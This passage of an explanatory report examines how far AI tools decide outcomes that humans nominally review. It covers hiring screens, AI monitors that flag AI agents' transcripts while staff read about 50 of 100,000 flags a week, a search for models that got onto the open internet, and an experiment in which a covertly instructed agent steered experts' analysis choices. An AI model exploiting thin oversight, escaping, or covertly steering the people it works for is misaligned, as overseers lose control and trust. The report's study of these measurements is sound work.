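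On average, 41.8 per cent of applications received a "do not recommend". If employers read every recommended application and none of the others, their reach would be 58.2 per cent. The data contain the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because, they argue, nobody could read all the applications for a position, which averaged 2,404.

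By the same reasoning, employers probably didn't read all of the roughly 1,400 applications that pymetrics recommended for a typical position, so their true reach may have been far below 58 per cent. But Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applicants, in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18 to 31 per cent of the time. Some pymetrics clients also preferred to see three or five grades instead of two, which may have made the 0.5 cutoff less decisive for them.

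Figures about employers in general are weaker still. Bommasani and colleagues report, citing an earlier publication, that over 90 per cent of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. This is a share of employers, not of applications, and it includes both firms whose software rejects people and firms whose software only sorts them. An employer whose recruiters read every file in the order the software suggests would count towards the 90 per cent, even though its reach is 100 per cent. A survey could ask directly about rejection without human review, but the answers would depend on whether the human-resources manager filling it in knew how the software was configured.

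An average can also hide large differences in whose applications get through. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white applicants and 52.5 per cent from Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues also checked each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect the true number of affected applications to be higher.

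### One screen for many employers

Reach usually describes one employer's applications. An applicant may care more about whether anyone reads her application anywhere. If ten employers each read 58 per cent of their applications and choose them independently, almost everyone who applies to all ten will have at least one reader. *Algorithmic monoculture*, where many organisations use the same or similar algorithms, could change that. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that systems with shared components tend to reject the same people.

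The pymetrics data fit this hypothesis. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position had a rejection rate of 41.8 per cent and decisions were independent, the shares would be about 3 per cent (0.418⁴) and 0.02 per cent (0.418¹⁰). This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rate and still found, for every number of applications, that more people received no recommendation than independent decisions would produce.

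The average person sent just 1.24 applications through pymetrics, and only about half a million people sent more than one. "Everywhere" covers only positions that used pymetrics, and the same people may have applied for other jobs.

One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone many times. Some companies used the same model as each other, so a rejection by one meant an automatic rejection by the other. This affected few applicants. More often, separate models weighted the same results similarly.

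For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of invented applicants whom no company called back closely matched the share expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may be specific to centralised screening.

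The comparison doesn't establish this, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even unrelated employers would tend to turn down the same weak candidates, which may explain some of the repetition in the pymetrics data. Separating the two causes would require sending the same real applicants through many unrelated screens.

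The researchers could, however, test whether the rejected people had merely applied for the wrong jobs. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so they had the company run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. At least 52 models recommended each of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

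The philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, has argued that only people whose applications a human considers have had a chance at the job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that getting past the screen is often worth little or nothing to someone who isn't hired, particularly if she never finds out that she got through. This objection is about fairness, but it also applies to some extent to measurement. If a recruiter would have rejected all 4 per cent after reading their files, the lack of a human reader changed none of the outcomes.

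### AI laboratories

People see the smallest shares at companies that use AI to monitor other AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Other AI systems check transcripts of the agents' work and flag anything that looks harmful, and employees then read a small selection.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, combines figures from two Anthropic publications. The number of flags, roughly 100,000 a week, comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The number that people read, about 50 a week, comes from the *Risk Report* (2026). One or two of every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies the total number of transcripts in the first row below.

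| | Per week | Share of all transcripts | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 100% | – |
| Flagged by AI monitors | about 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 100% |
| Read by people | about 50 | 0.00005 to 0.0001% | 0.05% |

People therefore read about 1 flag in 2,000, and at most one transcript in a million. These ratios are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the risk report is from August, while Anthropic published the measurements on 17 September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), and the two may cover different periods or different sets of transcripts. AI systems also filter and summarise the flags before the 50 reach a reviewer. If reviewers rely mainly on the summaries, the figure of 50 overstates how much they examine.

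Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's own reporting that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' transcripts went forward for review. That is a larger share than Anthropic's, but the two companies may distinguish routine from suspicious behaviour differently.

"Review" in such figures may not mean review by a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that in 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had got out onto the open internet. The search marked 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent, for closer review, and Anthropic used its own models for much of the work. One person working full time would need about 75 years to read 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each.

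Counts for customers' conversations also don't show how many a person read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying and gives it a priority score for human review. On one model, the system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Both figures compare one AI system with another. The system also wrongly flags about 1 per cent of harmless conversations, or 10,000 in every million, so reviewers are unlikely to read every flagged conversation.

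Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and 42,000 succeeded. If a person examined every appeal and no other bans, people would see about 3.5 per cent of bans. But the totals could be the same if software decided most of the appeals, or if employees checked many of the bans in advance.

One practical reason for such low figures is lack of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own Claude agents produce. A baseline in which people read everything is therefore unrealistic, at least at current staffing levels.

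### From reach to decision power

Reach sets an upper limit on one kind of human involvement. If employees read 50 of 100,000 flags, their judgement of individual flags can have decided at most 50 cases. They may still influence other cases. For example, they could use what they learn from the 50 to adjust the monitor, which would change how it treats thousands of later transcripts. Employers who used pymetrics influenced every score by choosing which current employees the model should learn from, though they may never have looked at a single rejected applicant.

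Low reach does not imply any minimum level of AI decision power, as the filter that removed only applicants without a driving licence shows. The published counts don't show whether employees would also have dismissed all 99,950 unread flags. If they would have disagreed about only one in a thousand, the software changed the outcome of about 100 cases a week, twice as many as they read.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flags are serious and employees can read only 50 a week, with or without a filter. A very good filter would give them 50 serious cases a week, while random selection would find about one every 20 weeks.

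Sarah Bana, another researcher on the pymetrics study, told the trade publication HCAMag (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) that nobody can validate a screening tool without observing how the people it rejects would have performed. She advises employers to let a small random sample of those people through and follow their progress, which would show whether the tool was right to reject them. A different test, in which recruiters read the same files without knowing the tool's recommendation, would show whether the employer would have rejected them anyway.

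## Override, agreement and rework rates in case records

When a person opens a case, the office's records usually show what they did with the AI's output. Of the AI outputs a person sees, the *override rate* is the share they reject or reverse, and the *agreement rate* is the share they accept. If the AI writes drafts instead of proposing answers, the *rework rate* is the share of drafts that a person substantially changes before using them. These rates are easy to collect, and both defenders and critics of AI tools quote them, often using the same number to support opposite conclusions.

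### The two parts of an override rate

A caseworker overrides the software when she disagrees with it and acts on her disagreement:

override rate = share of cases where she would disagree × chance that she acts on a disagreement

"Would disagree" refers to the caseworker's own judgement of the case, before the software has influenced it. Suppose two benefits offices each process 1,000 claims, and each office's caseworkers override the software 20 times in total.

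| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Claims where the caseworker alone would disagree | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that she acts on a disagreement | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Claims where she defers | 0 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

Compared with caseworkers judging alone, the software changed no decisions in one office and 18 per cent of them in the other, yet both offices recorded 98 per cent agreement between staff and the software. A high override rate is also ambiguous. If staff override 20 per cent of outputs, they could be overriding every output they disagree with, or they could disagree with 40 per cent and override only half of those.

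An office can narrow the possibilities without experimenting on live cases by giving a random sample of claims to pairs of caseworkers, who judge them separately without the software. When two caseworkers disagree, the software can match at most one of them, so on average a caseworker must disagree with the software at least half as often as with a colleague. If colleagues disagree on 20 per cent of claims, caseworkers disagree with the software on at least 10 per cent on average. An override rate of 2 per cent would then mean that they act on at most one in five of those disagreements, which would rule out the first office's explanation.

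Which outputs people reject also matters. Twenty overrides that catch the 20 worst errors are more useful than 20 scattered at random. Staff can be selective, as child-welfare call screeners in one US county were when they received faulty scores.

The override rate excludes cases that nobody reviewed. Suppose the platform's moderators check 4,000 of the day's 20,000 reports and reverse the software's rating on 400. Their override rate is 10 per cent, but they reversed only 2 per cent of all ratings and had no opportunity to reverse the 16,000 they didn't check. If the platform sent them only the 2,000 reports with the most doubtful ratings, the override rate would probably rise, even though people would be reviewing fewer cases.

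### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A computer calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or refuse it. The government intended the profile as advice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases.

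Some agreement would have occurred by chance. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the computer put about 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. A clerk who assigned profiles at random in those proportions would still have matched the computer 53 per cent of the time (0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33²). For agreement to rise from 53 to 99 per cent, clerks must either judge cases very similarly to the computer or defer to it a good deal.

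The job centres' opinions suggest that clerks deferred to the system rather than agreed with it. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These are shares of offices, not of profiles, so they don't give a disagreement rate, and an office could find a correct profile useless. But offices with such a low opinion of the system are unlikely to have thought it was right 99 times in 100. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

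Staff may also have decided some of the other 99 per cent. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to show that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Niklas describes some clerks who treated the computer's result as final, others who used it as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person wanted.

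The interview gave clerks room to influence the profile, because they had to match a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. Suppose a clerk thinks a man belongs in the second profile and picks whichever plausible option will put him there. The computer then produces the profile she wanted, and she accepts it. The file shows agreement, although she determined the outcome. An investigator could look for this by checking how often clerks re-entered answers before accepting a profile, or whether suspiciously many scores fell just on the generous side of a boundary.

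A national average also combines offices that work differently. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, finds that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors shape how staff oversee it. The 1 per cent could therefore come from many offices that never overrode a profile and a few that did so regularly.

Spain's VioGén system has a higher override rate and much more serious consequences. It estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again, and the police protection she receives depends on the result. Officers can change the score, but Eticas' external audit, *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022), cites earlier work reporting that it stays the same 95 per cent of the time. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data.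 Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95 per cent to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The two figures may come from the same count, so the second does not necessarily confirm the first.

The 95 per cent agreement rate doesn't establish Eticas' conclusion, in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Officers who judged every case carefully and disagreed with 5 per cent of the scores would produce the same rate.

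Later harm to the women shows that some scores were badly wrong, but not what officers would have done without the scores. About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. That figure can't show how well the scores work unless we know what share of all assessed women receive such scores. If 80 per cent do, they account for only 56 per cent of the killings, so the women with higher scores were at greater risk. Measuring the system's decision power requires knowing how officers would have rated the 55 women from the evidence alone, and they might have rated most of them as low risk too.

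The direction of the changes also matters. The Markup describes officers raising the risk level by hand. If nearly all changes are increases, a woman whose score is too low has some chance of a correction, but a score that is too high almost always stands. A single 5 per cent figure doesn't show this difference. Judges can also use the scores when considering restraining orders, and the police override rate doesn't measure how much judges rely on them.

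### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

People are less likely to act on a disagreement when doing so takes more effort. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. It applies written rules instead of a trained model, but its acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret as an AI system's.

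The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the documents show that officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The group's reading should be relatively reliable on such a concrete point, but the documents cannot show how much the requirement changes officials' behaviour.

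A simple model shows how it could. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *b* the time she would give up to avoid a mistake in either direction, and *c* the time it takes to write an explanation. She rejects the recommendation if:

*p* > ½ + *c* ÷ 2*b*

If a reviewer doesn't have to explain her rejections, she rejects any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write an explanation that takes 12 minutes, and she would give up 30 minutes to avoid a mistake, she rejects a recommendation only when she is more than 70 per cent sure it is wrong. She then accepts recommendations she thinks are 60 per cent likely to be wrong, so the override rate falls even though neither the tool nor her opinion of it has changed.

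Privacy International also found that officials have longer to reverse a decision to reject a recommendation than a decision to accept one. This could distort the statistics as well as the decisions. Once acceptances lock, officials can only change rejections into acceptances, so a final count would show fewer rejections than they first made.

*Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, records the Home Office's position. The Home Office told the ICO that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. These assurances are compatible with Privacy International's account, since the software can make rejections slower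 even if the Home Office has no targets and sincerely encourages staff to reject. Because of the extra step, the acceptance rate could overstate IPIC's effect if staff accept recommendations but never enter the actions in the other system.

The two sides also disagree about what an official is accepting. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. The Home Office says IPIC never recommends granting or refusing anything and only suggests which case to work on next. The Commissioner read the unredacted material and sided with the Home Office. If that is right, most of IPIC's influence is over which cases get attention. An override rate doesn't measure that influence, because when the rules leave out a person's file, there is no recommendation for an official to reject.

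Privacy International (2025) has since complained formally to the ICO that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. A published rejection rate would not settle the complaint, but the Home Office could test the form's influence by requiring an explanation for both acceptances and rejections, or for neither, on randomly chosen days. Any increase in rejections over ordinary days would show how many acceptances had depended on the form.

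The Home Office checks a random sample of data from each rule every year. If the checkers judged the sampled cases without seeing the tool's recommendations, and included some cases that the rules had left out, the Home Office would also learn how often people disagree with the tool.

### Edits to AI-drafted decisions

Rejecting a draft can take far more work than rejecting a score, because somebody has to write the replacement. Nevada is introducing a Google system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, in The Nevada Independent, reports that a referee, the official who hears the appeal, takes about three hours to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the system can produce one in five minutes. The referee must still sign the ruling. She is nearly finished if she agrees with the draft,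 but may have three hours' work ahead if she finds it unusable.

The time a referee saves depends on how much she still reads. Suppose two of the three hours go on reading the transcript and evidence and one on writing. A referee who still reads everything saves at most an hour. Getting close to five minutes means skipping most of the reading, which is why a critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* says the promised savings require a very cursory review. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* reported a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals when the state announced the plan, which would give referees a strong reason to be quick.

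The obvious way to measure rework is to compare the draft with the signed ruling, word by word:

edit share = (words added + words removed + words replaced) ÷ words in the draft

The share of words a referee edits is easy to calculate but a poor guide to what changed. In a 1,500-word ruling, a referee could reverse the outcome by inserting "not" before "guilty of misconduct" and replacing "denied" with "allowed", an edit share of about 0.1 per cent. She could also rewrite the whole account of the hearing in her own style, changing 40 per cent of the words, and leave the claimant with the same result. An office should therefore record separately whether the referee changed the outcome, changed a finding of fact or the legal ground, or only changed the wording.

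Even a carefully coded rework rate is ambiguous, because the referee has to notice a fault before she can correct it:

rework rate = share of drafts with a serious fault × chance that she notices × chance that she corrects it

A rate of 6 per cent could mean that 6 per cent of drafts are faulty and the referee catches and corrects them all. It could also mean that 30 per cent of drafts are faulty and the referee notices a quarter of those and corrects 80 per cent of the ones noticed.

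A log of edits will overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. The Nevada Independent reported that when the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. An experienced referee might spot a wrong citation just by reading the draft, but she would discover that the tool had missed a document only by going through the evidence herself.

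Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reported that the agency was still introducing the tool in March 2026, after lower accuracy than it wanted had delayed the launch. There was not yet a series of live rulings in which to count edits. The tests on old appeals can also show how often the tool disagrees with an independent person, because a referee had already decided each appeal without seeing an AI draft. Suppose the drafts reach a different outcome from the original ruling in 10 per cent of old appeals, but referees later change the outcome of only 2 per cent of live drafts. Unless the tool has improved or the live appeals are easier, referees are probably signing many rulings that they would have decided differently without the draft.

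The contract sets a 90 per cent success threshold in reviewers' assessments, according to Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026). How demanding this is depends on how reviewers make the assessments. Inattentive reviewing makes the threshold easier to meet if reviewers read the draft first and then say whether it is acceptable, but not if they compare the draft with a ruling they reached independently.

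Nevada has also said that when a referee disagrees with a draft, staff will revise it and the agency will investigate what happened. These investigations could produce a good record of serious errors, but they could also discourage referees from reporting disagreements, particularly if they can avoid an investigation by quietly editing the text.

In its description of the tool, published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, the state says the tool should make the application of the law more consistent. This suggests a way to measure the tool's influence without a log of edits. If appeals go to referees more or less at random, differences in how often each referee rules for claimants mostly reflect the referees themselves. If those differences narrowed sharply after the tool arrived, that would suggest the drafts are pulling referees towards the same answers, but it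 would not show whether those answers were better.

### Review time

The time a person spends on a case helps distinguish careful agreement from a quick sign-off. The best-known figure comes from the US health insurer Cigna and its PxDx system, which flags claims where the procedure doesn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the criticism and describes PxDx as simple software for checking codes on common, low-cost procedures.

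The doctors reportedly signed denials in batches, so 1.2 seconds is an average, not the time spent on any particular file. That average still limits how much they could have contributed, because nobody can read a patient's records that quickly. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a doctor with half an hour per claim might have denied the same ones if the rules for matching procedures and diagnoses were sound. Patients have sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to go ahead. The judge was deciding whether the claims were legally adequate, not whether the allegations were true.

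Long review times are less informative than very short ones. A file can stay open on a screen while the caseworker is at lunch, or she can spend 20 minutes finding reasons for the answer the software already gave her. Comparing times within the same office is more useful. If staff spend as long on cases where they accept the AI's output as they did on similar cases before the office used AI, they are probably still examining the cases. If acceptances take 30 seconds and rejections take 20 minutes, staff may be looking closely only when they notice something obvious, or the rejections may take longer to write up.

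An override rate can fall over time because the tool is improving or because reviewers are tiring. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. Review times may not distinguish between these causes, since people reasonably spend less time checking a more accurate tool. An office can tell the causes apart by re-examining a random sample of accepted cases, or by adding cases with a known right answer to the normal workload.

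### Reversals on appeal

Appeals bring in a second decision-maker, who often has more time and evidence. But people who appeal tend to have more at stake, stronger cases or better help than those who don't, so they are not a random sample. Someone who never learns why she was refused may not know she has grounds to appeal.

A lawsuit filed in November 2023 against the US insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, because more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps to guide care.

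Suppose both of the alleged figures are right, and that every reversal corrects a wrong denial. Of 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and win 180. Those 180 were wrong and the other 20 appealed denials were right. Nothing is known about the remaining 99,800. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent:

180 ÷ 100,000 ≤ error rate ≤ (180 + 99,800) ÷ 100,000

Even a true error rate of 90 per cent would not measure nH Predict's decision power, since human reviewers might have denied the same care without it. How closely employees followed the tool's estimates, and whether managers required them to, would be more direct evidence. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Under such a target, close agreement is evidence of employees' instructions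 but little evidence of their medical opinions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Appeal rules also affect the reversal rate. Poland's profiling law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained anyway under administrative law, but anyone who didn't know of that route would be missing from a count of reversals. In Nevada, a claimant who loses before the referee can go to court, but Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so it could uphold a ruling that its judge would have decided the other way. Few reversals in court would therefore be weak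 evidence that referees had checked the drafts properly.

Nevada's tool also affects how well its appeals check earlier decisions. Until now, a referee's reversal has meant that a second person looked at the claim and disagreed with the refusal. If an AI writes the referee's ruling, the reversal rate will partly measure how often the AI disagrees with the original decision.

### What a useful log would hold

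The most valuable entry in a case record is the person's own judgement, recorded before she sees the AI output. Campagner and colleagues' measures depend on it, and it lets an office count the parts of the override formula that would otherwise be unknown.

Asking for a first judgement takes time and may change behaviour, so an office could do it for only a random sample of cases. About 700 cases would be enough to estimate a 20 per cent disagreement rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Comparing final decisions in the sample with those in other cases would show whether writing down a first answer makes people stick to it. For drafted rulings, a referee would have to read the whole hearing before giving a first answer and would lose much of the time the tool saves, so the sample might have to be smaller and the estimate less precise.

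The log should keep the exact output the caseworker saw, including the software version and any score or summary. If staff re-entered the information, the log should also keep every earlier output, because otherwise workarounds like those in Poland would look like agreement. It should record the direction of each change and the reason for it. To keep accepting and overriding equally easy, the form should ask for a reason of similar length for either decision, or ask for reasons only in a random sample of both. Reasons for accepting would also be informative, since a caseworker who can mention only the score has probably not looked at much else.

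The log should show which documents the referee opened and for how long, as well as the total time she spent. A referee who signs a ruling without opening the transcript cannot have checked the draft against it, even if the draft was on her screen for an hour.

A complete entry also includes later outcomes, such as an appeal, a corrected payment or a further report of violence. Because appealed cases are not representative of all cases, the office should also send a random sample of decisions to a second reviewer who sees neither the AI output nor the first decision. That sample should include cases that the screening stage never passed to a person, which would otherwise be missing from the log.

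## Laboratory experiments that change the AI's recommendation

Even with a complete log, researchers can't separate the effect of the software's advice on a caseworker's decision from the effect of the facts behind it, because the software recommends stopping payment on the more suspicious claims. Comparing claims with identical facts doesn't help. Software that follows fixed rules gives them all the same recommendation, so none of them shows what the caseworker would have done if the recommendation had been different.

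A researcher can get around this by randomly choosing whether the software recommends stopping or paying each claim. The claims in the two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If caseworkers' decisions differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the recommendation must have caused the difference. Most such experiments use invented cases, because an agency could hardly give its staff random recommendations about real claimants.

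A fair coin also makes the agreement rate meaningful, because someone who ignores the advice will match it half the time. In terms of the earlier *p*₁ and *p*₀ (the chances of choosing option A when the AI recommends A and when it recommends B):

agreement = ½*p*₁ + ½(1 − *p*₀)

recommendation effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 2 × agreement − 1

Agreement of 75 per cent therefore means an effect of 50 percentage points. This conversion would not work for the 99 per cent agreement in Poland's job centres, because the computer there assigned each profile based on the facts of the case.

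### Choosing among equally qualified applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults online and asked them to choose people to interview for 16 kinds of job. In each round, a participant saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). The fifth described experience in a different occupation and was plainly unsuitable.

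ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people then rated them, and for each job the researchers used the four histories with the most similar ratings. Names and club memberships indicated each candidate's race.

The experiment used no working AI system; the researchers decided what the "AI" would recommend. In the most biased rounds, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of selections with a white majority.

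| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One white candidate and one other | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Both white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Both of the other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

The recommendation effect is about 81 points for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and 71 points for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. For high-status jobs, the effect compared with no AI is about half as large, at 41 points in one direction and 40 in the other.

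Milder AI bias also carried over to participants' choices. Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates and set the simulated AI to match. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants made majority-white selections 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, those figures were 26 and 25 per cent.

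The 81 points measure the change in which group got most of the interviews. The effect on each candidate was smaller, because three of the four suitable candidates got an interview whatever the AI recommended. When the AI favoured white candidates, participants chose an average of 1.90 of the two white candidates, so each had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview. When it favoured the other two candidates, the average fell to 1.09, or about a 55 per cent chance each. The AI's recommendation therefore changed a candidate's chance of an interview by about 41 points.

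Wilson and colleagues also discarded 774 of the 2,300 rounds completed by the 575 people they recruited. They dropped 345 because the participant chose the unsuitable candidate, which they treated as a sign of inattention, and 429 because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended each group. This left 1,526 rounds from 528 people. The error affected only the neutral and mildly biased rounds, so it has little bearing on the 81 points.

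The first exclusion probably makes the effect look larger. Someone who ignored the AI and ticked three names at random would pick the unsuitable candidate 60 per cent of the time. Someone who ticked the AI's two choices and one other name at random would pick him only a third of the time, since the AI never recommended him. Dropping the rounds in which he was picked therefore removes more people who ignored the advice than people who followed it blindly. But too few rounds were dropped to explain the result. If the advice had no effect in those rounds, and they were spread evenly across the conditions, the overall effect would still be about 69 points.

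Another weakness of the comparison with no AI is that the round without recommendations always came first, so any effect of practice or tiredness is mixed up with the effect of the AI. The 81-point difference doesn't have this problem, because it compares different people whom the researchers randomly assigned to recommendations with opposite biases.

Some participants followed advice that they later rated as poor. For high-status jobs, the chance that these people made a majority-white selection was 44.6 points lower when the AI favoured the other candidates than when it made no recommendation. Among people who called the advice unimportant, choices moved by an average of 49 points when the AI went against racial stereotypes about job status, but by only 4 points when it followed them. Wilson and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and participants rated the advice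 after making their choices, so the difference is weak evidence. The results still suggest that an employer cannot rule out influence by asking recruiters whether they think the tool is good.

Participants' hiring experience made no clear difference, but probably few of them were professional recruiters. Each received $8.65 however well they chose, and nobody would have to work with the people they picked.

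### Judgement calls in a data analysis

A more recent experiment, described by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, used a working AI system and 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what. Anthropic announced the results in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* on 27 October 2026.

The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advice service for the members of an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and otherwise to close it. The board had not said what it meant by productivity, so the analysts had to choose a measure, and they had three other choices of method to make before giving a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options,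 and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the result for each choice:

| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
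| Farms covered | Only those using the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up the choice, treat the assigned option as its own view and make the best honest case for it. It was told not to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

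Across the four choices, analysts agreed with the agent 86 per cent of the time. The formula for a fair coin converts this to an effect of 72 points (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst reacted against the advice, the agent determined 72 per cent of the choices, and the other 14 points of agreement were chance matches. 新智元 reported in its headline that the AI controls 86 per cent of the experts' key decisions, but that figure includes the chance matches.

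According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of the decisions, so many analysts had no view for it to override. In 39 per cent, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where analysts stated a preference first, they switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. One of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the choices in a single line.

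The researchers publicly registered their planned analysis only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is a safeguard against choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for more caution about borderline results.

### How earlier choices settled the recommendation

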